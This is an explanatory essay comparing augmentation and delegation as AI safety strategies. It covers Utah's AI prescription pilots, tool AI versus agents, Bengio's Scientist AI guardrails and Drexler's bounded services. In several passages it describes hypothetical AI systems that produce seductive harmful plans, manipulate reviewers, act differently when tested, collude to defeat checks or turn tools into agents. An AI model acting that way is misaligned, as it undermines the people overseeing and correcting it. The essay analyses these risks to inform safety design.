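# Augmenting human judgment or delegating to autonomous AI: two strategies for keeping AI safe

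## Advice, action and who decides

Augmentation and delegation are two strategies for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Augmentation means using AI to improve a decision that a person still makes. Delegation means letting an AI system make and carry out a decision without a person approving each step. Under delegation, safety depends on the system's reliability, its aims and how well people check its conduct. Both strategies leave some room for human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, correct, override or stop what an AI system does, but they differ in when the person gets involved.

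### One prescription under five arrangements

A patient with mild acne wants a prescription. A physician can choose the drug unaided, or AI can take over more and more of the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the drug | Who can stop the order | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | The physician | The physician, then the pharmacist or the patient | The physician |
| AI advises | The physician, with a suggestion on the screen | The same people | The physician |
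| AI acts after approval | The AI, subject to a physician's yes or no | The physician, before the order leaves | The physician who approved it, and the company |
| AI acts while a person watches | The AI | A physician, if quick enough; otherwise the pharmacist or the patient | A supervising physician and the company |
| AI acts alone | The AI | The pharmacist or the patient; for the whole system, the company or a regulator | Whomever the law names, since no physician looked at the case |

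AI advice is augmentation, and the last two arrangements are delegation. Approval before action counts as augmentation only as long as the physician weighs the case, because a physician who signs everything has effectively delegated the decision to the AI.

Utah is trying several of these arrangements in stages on real patients. A state office can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, and in autumn 2026 it let Nolla Health offer adults AI-issued prescriptions for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the last stage, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial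 Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter review at the start and looser review later. Two physicians must approve each order at first, but by the final stage a monthly audit has to cover only 10% of orders, so up to 90% could reach patients without any physician reading them.

Every order goes out under the licence of a supervising physician. The physician's part shrinks over time, so in the later stages he or she answers for orders that he or she may never have seen. Patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself. It is unclear how courts will divide the blame, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the liability rules for AI in care decisions as not yet fully settled. It is also uncertain whether the AI may legally prescribe, because a state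 can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all.

The power to stop an order also moves to people further from the case. In Utah's refill pilots, pharmacists can send an AI-generated refill to a physician, patients can ask for a human at any point, and the state can end an agreement for any reason. After a severe adverse event, the company must go back to having physicians review every order. The state's medical licensing board has no such power because its role is advisory. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The state refused. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a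 physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of approval before action, but the board was worried about the later phases, which it does not cover. The officials described lighter checks for those phases. In the second phase, a clinician reviews each refill soon after the AI issues it, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample. The system has to prove safe in each phase before the next one starts.

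### The same model as a tool and as an agent

Many current AI products run on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and, on its own, only produces new text in reply to a request. Text that names a cream and a dose is advice when it appears on a physician's screen, but it becomes a prescription if a second program passes it to a pharmacy's ordering system.

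Repeating that step produces an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may issue, such as searching the web or sending a file. When the model's text contains a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another command, and the cycle continues until the task ends or something stops it. One company can therefore sell a model as an adviser while another builds an agent on the same model.

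Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate five levels of autonomy with one model, one set of tools and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the first level, the user plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent offers search terms and summaries. At the second, they divide a shared plan, and the user can take over any part of it. At the third, the agent plans and works for long stretches; the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. At the fourth, the agent consults the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for something risky. At the fifth, the user watches. The model is equally capable at every level, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its abilities. The scenario is invented,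 so it cannot show whether a user at the fourth level would still be paying attention when the agent asked for help or approval.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which roughly means how much the system can do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy. A designer can adjust both. Nolla's system is similar to the agent with the calculator because it can pick only from treatments that people approved in advance, and after its first stage it no longer waits for a physician in routine cases.

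Engineers have graded automation in steps like these for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The labels change meaning from scale to scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists one scale in which the "consultant" is an AI that a person calls on, and another, by Feng and colleagues, in which the consultant is the person.

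### Three dangers

AI can cause harm by making mistakes, by being misused, or by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies both mistakes and unintended aims as malfunctions. But a human reviewer has a different job in each of the three cases, and the argument for keeping a person in charge has a different weakness in each.

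An honest error is one with no aim behind it, such as inventing a fact or overlooking an interaction between two drugs. A person in charge may know something the system does not, and can catch the error before anyone takes the drug. Bengio and colleagues note that agents make ordinary failures more dangerous because they act on their own and leave people less chance to step in. Human review helps only if the reviewer really checks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes that less likely and is hard to see from outside. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That figure could reflect good recommendations or clinicians who tend to accept whatever is on the screen. Utah's requirement of 95% agreement before physicians step back has the same limitation. Having physicians choose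 a treatment before they see the AI's choice would be more informative. The disagreements are also more useful to examine than the average agreement rate. In the first months of the Doctronic pilot, the company rated none of the disagreements it reported above "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

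Misuse starts with a person who wants something harmful, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or a drug to sell on. Human approval helps when the wrongdoer is someone other than the approver. It can stop a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database for an agent to read and follow, if the approver notices the odd request. But it gives no protection when the approver has bad intentions, and augmentation then makes the wrongdoer more capable. An AI adviser would not stop a physician who sells prescriptions, for example. Fixed limits on the system can do more here than a human reviewer. Outside testers who deliberately attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, and the state is reassured partly because hard stops keep the system from dispensing controlled substances at all.

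The third danger, which researchers call misalignment, is that a model can end up with the wrong aims. Training, rather than line-by-line instructions, shapes a modern model's aims, and it can shape them wrongly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Experts disagree widely about how far this could go. Some think AI systems could escape human control so completely that humanity dies out, while others think the systems will never be capable of this or that monitoring will catch them.

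Keeping a person in charge helps against misalignment because a system that can only propose plans needs someone else to carry out a bad one. The weakness of requiring approval before action is that the person judges the plan from what the system presents. In another experiment in the same report, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often.

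A good record under review may not be enough to justify removing the review either. Bengio and colleagues report that models more and more often distinguish tests from real use. Utah's staged method assumes that a system will behave without review much as it did under review. That seems reasonable for software that picks from a short list of creams, but much less so for a general-purpose model that can detect when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues also mention that people could lose control of outcomes more gradually, by coming to rely on AI for too many decisions. Augmentation offers little protection against this and could cause it if done carelessly.

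### The partnership idea, 1960 and 1962

The case for pairing people with computers predates these worries and was originally about getting more done. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one and hoped it was not typical.

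Licklider called the partnership "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after "a fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He already saw a poor substitute for partnership in large information and control systems, where the human operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. A physician who signs whatever the software proposes is in much the same position.

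Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example was an architect who uses a computer as a "clerk". The architect lays out a building on a hillside, and the computer redraws it and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart treated the person, tools, language, working methods and training as one system, and held that the best way to improve it was to consider the parts together. On that view, a hospital that buys better software but gives its physicians no time to read the output has changed only one part of the system.

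Neither man was proposing a safeguard against the machine. Their argument holds as long as people and computers together do better than computers alone, and Licklider expected that advantage to end. After that, anyone who still wants a person to decide needs a separate argument based on safety.

### The order of the choices

Someone deciding whether to use AI to assist people or to act for them in a particular kind of decision can start with the system's design. The most cautious option is tool AI, which works out an answer and leaves the action to people. If that is too restrictive, designers can divide the work among AI services that each do one bounded job, or have a person steer a language model at every step. The next step is to test whether the person adds anything, by comparing the person and the AI together with the better of the two alone. Medicine offers evidence from software that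 advises clinicians. If people do add something, they have to stay good enough at the task to catch errors. If they don't, the question is when an AI may act alone, which leaders of AI companies argued about publicly in November 2026. Competition puts pressure on any answer, because a firm that pays people to decide may lose business to one that does not. Keeping people in charge may therefore require rules and incentives that apply to both firms.

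## Choosing AI that answers and leaves the action to people

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that wanted to build a very powerful AI agent with safe goals. He argued that the group had overlooked tool AI, a safer design that most software already followed.

### Karnofsky's proposal

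*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of part of the critique, uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions. As long as calculating and executing are separate steps in the code, a programmer can replace execution with display. Karnofsky expected tools to make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect them to trick users, because the program isn't written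 to choose what it displays in order to maximise anything.

He distinguished his tool from an oracle, the usual name for an AI that only answers questions. His tool had no goals, so it did not need to be confined. As he read the institute's writings, an oracle was an agent that people had either locked in a box or given a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully.

Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard in conversation. Some people told him that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others worried that a program might do something dangerous to collect data. He said that a tool could instead recommend collecting more data and explain why, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.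 Utah's staged approach to AI prescriptions follows much the same logic. He also considered the worry that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, disputed the idea that software naturally takes the form of advice. He pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking permission. People notice the software that communicates with them and overlook the rest. Human advice often costs too much or adds too little, a point that the writer Gwern Branwen later developed into an economic case against tool AI. These examples show that unsupervised software is common, but they are weak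 evidence about whether it would be safe in a much more capable system, because a memory allocator can't do much harm.

### Harmful plans that score well

Yudkowsky's more serious reply was about the calculation that tools and agents share. Google Maps cannot check every possible route. Route planners typically use a method such as A* search, which explores the most promising roads first, and faster versions of it do not guarantee the best route. A problem like curing a disease has far more possible plans than a map has routes, and nobody can measure exactly how close a half-finished plan is to success. The program will return a plan that scores well and is easy for its search method to find, and leaving the execution to people does not improve that plan.

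The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a program that researchers had set to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The winning design met the formal requirement in a way nobody had intended, by turning the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom added that a sufficiently sophisticated search might start to plan how to run itself, and so behave like an agent before it had displayed any result.

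In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012), a researcher on AI risk, imagined asking a superintelligent tool for a ranked list of plans to prevent human suffering. He suggested that the list might begin with killing everyone by engineered plague, then by nuclear weapons, then by nanobots, and might never reach a plan that people would accept. A reader would reject all of these plans if they were described this plainly. Harmful plans that look good are a bigger problem, and ranking tends to push them towards the top.

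*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses Goodhart's law to explain why optimising a measurable stand-in for what people want gets them more of it at first, but less past a certain point. People use stand-ins because what they want is hard to write down. The paper repeats an apocryphal story about a factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Similarly, when plans are ranked by a score, a plan can come top because it is good or because the score overrates it, and a wider search finds more plans that the score badly overrates.

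Suppose, as an illustration, that 2% of all plans are harmful, but 40% of the few top-ranked ones are, and that a human reviewer catches 80% of harmful plans. A top-ranked plan is harmful and gets through 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% of the time, compared with 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4% for a plan drawn at random. The risk is 20 times higher, even though the reviewer is equally good in both cases. To get the top-ranked plans down to 0.4%, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of the harmful ones.

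| How the program picks a plan | Harmful before review | Harmful and approved, if the reviewer catches 80% | Harmful and approved, if the reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| At random from the top tenth | 20% at most | 4% at most | 10% at most |
| From the very top | 40% | 8% | 20% |

Nobody would use a random plan, since almost all would be useless. Drawing at random from the top tenth is a compromise. The user would usually give up the best plan, but even if every harmful plan ranked in the top tenth, only a fifth of the plans there would be harmful. The last column matters because a bad plan that ranks highly partly because it looks attractive is probably harder to catch than an ordinary bad one.

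Defenders of tool AI answer that people can look at the bad plans and fix the program. Armstrong agreed that even a list of terrible plans is useful, because engineers can see from it that they described the goal badly. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described a procedure using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. Engineers would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more only after the program had reliably produced good policies. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input and that its plans are bare output signals, so there would be nothing readable to print. Karnofsky said he meant AIXI only as an illustration, and that programmers regularly build clear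 displays for software whose inner workings they could not follow.

Trial and error is an advantage of tools, because a bad plan on a screen does very little harm, but it works only for faults that people notice. If the program in the example keeps offering top-ranked plans until one passes, and the reviewer never rejects a good plan, about 12% of the approved plans will be harmful. Engineers who adjust the score until they stop seeing bad plans may have removed only the bad plans they could recognise.

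### Plans that readers cannot check

Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but Yudkowsky wrote that the true explanation for the move would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. An AI tool might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted.

One obvious fix, requiring plans that people can understand, gives the search something else to optimise. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program could arrive at this answer if it scored plans by how accurate the patient's beliefs were. If it scored only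 the final outcome, it could give false answers that led people to do what it rated as good.

Armstrong thought that summarising was "nearly the entirety of the problem". A real plan might tell people to fund one laboratory and email a particular politician, or it might be a string of computer commands, so people would be judging the summary rather than the plan. If engineers defined a good summary as one that people would later agree was good, a plan to rewire people's minds so that they agreed would score well. People also can't compare summaries of a plan they don't understand. They could train the tool to summarise toy problems well, but it might still misdescribe a plan that affects everyone.

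A summary also has to leave things out, because a tool that reported every consequence of a plan would never finish. Yudkowsky described two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A tool that does not represent music as valuable may not mention the loss.

Some commenters replied that Armstrong was imagining something far more powerful and opaque than Karnofsky had proposed. They suggested weaker tools whose knowledge people could read, or a chain in which people monitor a modest AI that monitors a stronger one. Karnofsky said that a driver can judge a route on a map without seeing the calculations. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its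 engineers had good ways of finding out, but neither of them had checked. Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his own AI readable and guessed that this might be 30% of the total trouble.

People can also check some answers without relying on an explanation. Yudkowsky noted that researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that can solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. But anyone can check a solution by making the moves. Bostrom thought that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for problems like this, where answers are hard to find but easy to verify. The cancer protein is an intermediate case, since a laboratory can make and test it before any patient takes it. A plan to reform an economy or win a war can be fully tested only by carrying it out. Tool AI is therefore a much better safeguard for solving mathematical problems and designing molecules than for making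 policy.

### Plans that make the tool an agent

A good plan uses whatever resources are available, including the AI itself. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this becomes truer as the AI gets smarter. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the software into another system or getting people to consult the tool so often that it took control through them.

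In his earlier post, Armstrong also argued that a tool's plans would tend to be seductive. A plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would fail, because people would stop after the first few deaths. Plans succeed when people don't want to stop them, at least until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, and preferred oracles. Bostrom also saw advantages in oracles, because their builders can confine them and restrict their goals, but he warned that an oracle could give its operators enormous power and would do little to protect them from using it foolishly.

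Commenters on Armstrong's post and Karnofsky's objection noticed that whether the plans would be seductive depends on what the program scores. It could score the results of people carrying out the plan, or the results of displaying it, which include how people would react. A program that scores the effects of its displays is effectively an agent that acts through words. Karnofsky's instructions describe a program that scores plans as if people had already agreed to them, so persuasive wording would not raise a plan's score. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could display plans without considering their effect on people, because explaining something well seems to require predicting what the listener will understand.

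Karnofsky's scoring could still rank "build an agent" first, since it might be the most effective plan. One defender, commenting on Armstrong's later post, argued that a tool told to do something and then stop would not create an agent that kept going. But that instruction only makes the tool stop after suggesting a plan, and doesn't limit what the plan contains. The same defender remarked that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is a fair point about software that can only output roads, but a general-purpose tool has no such restriction, so its safety depends on people recognising a plan to build an agent and refusing it.

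Companies built agents out of language models because customers wanted them, without needing a cunning plan from a tool. Karnofsky was right that a very general program could answer questions without acting, but people have added the execution step anyway.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed a more technical version of the same idea. He and his co-authors want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only output would be probabilities.

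In their view, today's language models do not meet this standard. A model that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and companies then train it further to give answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead combine a world model that produces theories with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions.

The world model gives each theory a weight, following Bayes' rule:

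weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × prior probability of the theory

The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely before anyone looks at the data. Bengio and his co-authors use this to argue that hidden agendas are unlikely, since describing an agent with secret goals would take many extra bits and would probably make the theory fit the data less well.

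The inference machine averages over the theories instead of choosing one:

P(answer | question) = sum over all theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the evidence equally well, but the chance of serious harm is 1% under one and 61% under the other. The inference machine should average the two and report 31%, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way could settle on the reassuring theory and confidently report 1%. No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum, learning partly from artificial examples that the world model generates. Bengio and his co-authors expect more computing power to make the approximation more accurate and safer. They acknowledge that researchers had so far tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

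The system would also have to separate what is true from what people say. If its data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would record only that someone wrote this, and would estimate separately whether the sentence is true. A user who asked whether something is true could then get that estimate rather than a prediction of what a person would say.

Several restrictions are meant to keep the system from having goals. It would train on a fixed set of data and never receive a reward for what happened after it gave an answer. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Forecasts can change the events they predict, as an election forecast might, so users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Each question should also have exactly one correct probability, so that the system can't choose an answer for its effects. Contradictory questions have no correct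 probability, so the system should refuse them.

This approach addresses the worry about manipulation more concretely than Karnofsky did, because it specifies how to train the system as well as what to do with its output. It is less helpful against harmful plans that score well. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, including plans that exploit loopholes in a safety rule.

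### Using a predictor to guard agents

One use for Scientist AI is augmentation in the ordinary sense of helping human researchers. It could suggest the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, and people could then carry them out.

Scientist AI's other main use is as a guardrail that checks what another AI proposes to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would first work out the plausible meanings of the relevant safety rule. A rule against disrupting a service, for example, might forbid any interruption or only a long one. Scientist AI would then estimate the probability that the patch breaks the rule on at least one plausible reading, and block the patch if that probability was above a limit people had set.

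With a guardrail, a person sets the limit but does not approve each action, so the guardrail is a way of making delegation safer. An agent that searches hard for actions that pass the check will tend to find the cases the check gets wrong, which is also a problem when a human reviews selected plans. Bengio and his co-authors say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and they would give it extra computing time to deal with attacks. They leave open whether it could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals. *AI Safety* recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible because so much would otherwise depend on a single estimate.

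### LawZero and the 2026 safety argument

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. As of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

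It has also published a detailed safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To help bring about a major disaster, a predictor would usually have to underestimate harm many times, in a coordinated way. Very few of the possible predictors would do that, they argue, and training gives no direct reward for doing it. They prove that, under certain assumptions:

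probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with similar training error. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

Those numbers are invented, and the theorem is reassuring only if C and R are small. The paper argues that they are, but it sets out requirements for a system and has no finished method for separating facts from claims. The theorem addresses misalignment inside a single predictor, which is an important source of harmful answers. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. The predictor could also have learned something it cannot express in words, a problem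 the paper only partly solves.

### Wrapping a predictor in an agent

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, as people do with language models. The loop repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, then carries out the answer. The predictor needs no memory or goal, because the surrounding program supplies both.

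Bengio and his co-authors suggest security measures, laws, and a second copy of Scientist AI that refuses dangerous requests. The second copy helps only if the person running the system leaves it switched on. Someone with an unguarded copy could use it to build an agent, so access to the model matters a great deal.

They also suggest that developers who want a powerful agent could start by turning Scientist AI into one, with its guardrails in place. This might well be safer than today's agents, because people would write the agent's goals into code that others could inspect instead of relying on whatever goals training had produced. But it would no longer be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a badly chosen goal could still lead to a harmful plan. One way to limit the damage is to give each system only a narrow job, as the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed, so that an agent built around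 one can do less.

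## Splitting the work among bounded AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of systems that each do one kind of job, as translation software does. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Much of the earlier writing on long-term AI risk had instead imagined a single, very capable agent.

Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk at an AI safety workshop. It is both a forecast of how AI will develop and advice on how to build it, so the advice could be sound even if the forecast is wrong.

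### Services that build other services

A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Shah's (2019) summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system with bounded results, resources and working time. Drexler often used translation as an example. Superb translation would require a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives, but the system's task would still end when it produced the translated text.

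The collection becomes general because developing new services is itself a service. When a client needs something new, development services work out what the client means, suggest a design, train a new system or combine existing ones, and test the result. The collection could eventually do any task that people can do, even if no single service could. In Drexler's account, comprehensive AI services (CAIS) thereby provide the generality associated with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

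He also expected AI to speed up its own development. AI research consists of human tasks, so as AI advances and people can automate more of those tasks, they will automate more and more of the research. In 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods. On Drexler's account, the improvement happens across a whole field's tools, and each tool can stay fixed until people replace it with a tested new version. He thought basic research could therefore move fast with little human guidance, while systems that act in the world would need much more. Some of Karnofsky's critics, by contrast, had assumed that very advanced AI would have to come from a program that rewrites itself.

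Agents are an optional product of this process. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, can pool the experience of a fleet, train a new version centrally and test it before installing it, so no car has to modify itself on the road. Drexler argued that clients who could order any such product would gain little from a single self-modifying agent that does everything.

### Why bounded tasks might be safer

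Bostrom argued that agents with very different long-term goals would share subgoals, such as protecting themselves and gathering resources. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals that concern the future. Surviving until next week would not help a system translate one sentence now, however intelligent the system is, and any effort it spent on survival would make it less efficient.

Training can reinforce this, because if developers penalise a system for using computing power and causing side effects, it should lose abilities that the task doesn't need. Drexler compared this to vehicle design, where no single vehicle can be both as fast as a racing car and as roomy as a bus. Shah thought this argument overlooked the more worrying case of a system that keeps learning or planning while in use.

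Developers can also limit the information each part has. Even if they don't understand how a neural network works inside, they can control what data it receives and erase its memory after each task, and a part can't pass on information it doesn't have. They can also supply a skill as an outside service, so that the part doesn't need to develop the skill itself and people can see when the part uses it. Drexler gave the example of a system that organises food production. People would expect it to call on services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

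Several systems can check one another's work, provided they don't collude. Collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, interact repeatedly, and can succeed without all of them taking part. Drexler would therefore use many systems with different training, information and aims. Each would decide without remembering earlier rounds, and a single critic could expose a deceptive plan.

### A vaccine programme divided into services

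The researcher Nate Soares warned that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that biomedical research consists of many different tasks, and that developers would be unlikely to train one system to do them all as a single job. The table below applies his approach to an invented case in which a health ministry wants a vaccine against a new respiratory virus.

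| Step | Who does it | Information supplied | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal, budget and acceptable risks | **People** at the ministry | Everything available | None |
| Propose plans | Several AI services with different training | The virus's genome, published research, the goal and limits | Rival proposals, and which past plans people accepted |
| Criticise each plan | Separate AI services | The plan and published research | Which service proposed it |
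| Forecast results | Another AI service | The plan and data from past trials | The critics' verdicts |
| Present the choices | Another AI service | Plans, criticisms and forecasts | Which plan officials already favour |
| Choose a plan | **People** at the ministry | The options, with the full criticisms and forecasts | None |
| Carry out the approved laboratory stage | AI services that run equipment and order supplies | Instructions and a budget for that stage | Later stages of the plan |
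| Approve human trials, then general use | **People** on ethics committees and at the regulator | All results so far | None |

Drexler regarded human oversight as part of clinical work, since laws and institutional rules already require it. AI could help by describing what a research proposal would mean for patients and pointing out the parts most likely to worry people.

Suppose three plans survive criticism. Plan A would take 10 months, cost $400 million and protect 85% of recipients. Plan B would give the same protection in 14 months for $250 million. Plan C would take 15 months, cost $450 million and protect 80%. The presentation service can drop C, because A is better in every respect. It should leave the choice between A and B to the ministry, which has to decide whether getting the vaccine four months sooner is worth an extra $150 million. Drexler recommended this approach because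 people's preferences don't always reduce to a single score.

The presentation service could still steer the ministry by describing one plan more attractively. Drexler's remedy was much like Karnofsky's, which was to score each plan as if people had already accepted it. But Drexler conceded that developers competing for customers may end up rewarding advice that is appealing but harmful.

The critics are especially important because a search can still find harmful plans that score well even when the work is split up. If each critic catches 60% of such plans and three critics make their mistakes independently, only 6.4% of the plans (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) will get past all three. If the critics share the same blind spots, 40% will get past them, the same as with one critic.

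Withholding information also leaves a gap, because the plan has to pass from the proposers to the services that carry it out, and it can contain hidden instructions. The laboratory services therefore need limits that the plan can't change, such as a spending cap and a fixed list of materials.

### Whether one integrated system would do better

Shah accepted that services would probably come first, because they need less computing power. But he expected a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had overtaken systems that people had divided into parts.

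Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, gave the writing of his own essay as a counterexample in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo didn't object to an AI with parts, but he thought that requiring people to specify or understand each part would make it uncompetitive with an AI that learned its own internal structure. This leaves CAIS with a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive.

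Drexler replied to Shah by email that a single agent seems simpler only because its workings are hidden, and that it would still have to do and coordinate all the same tasks. In his report, he had also allowed for training a service end to end on its own job. His response is a good answer to the claim that integration eliminates the work, but a weaker one to Ngo, who was comparing boundaries that people draw with boundaries that a system learns.

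The blogger Scott Alexander wondered in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* whether services could handle problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People deal with these using common sense from many areas of life. Drexler agreed that some services would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they went, but did not think this would make them agents. Alexander also asked how far thinking can be separated from agency. A person working on a hard problem constantly chooses what to read next and whom to ask, and an AI that does the same is already choosing a series of actions.

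### Bounded services in a chain

A service limited to one hour per run is bounded, but a program could run it 1,000 times and pass its notes from each run to the next. The result would be a 1,000-hour project with one continuing goal.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a similar problem in the comments on Shah's summary. He asked why someone couldn't connect a planning service to one that executes plans, and connect both to the internet. If the planner's task was to cure cancer, its plan might involve deceiving anyone who could interfere, or even causing human extinction. The planner would have finished its bounded task once it produced the plan.

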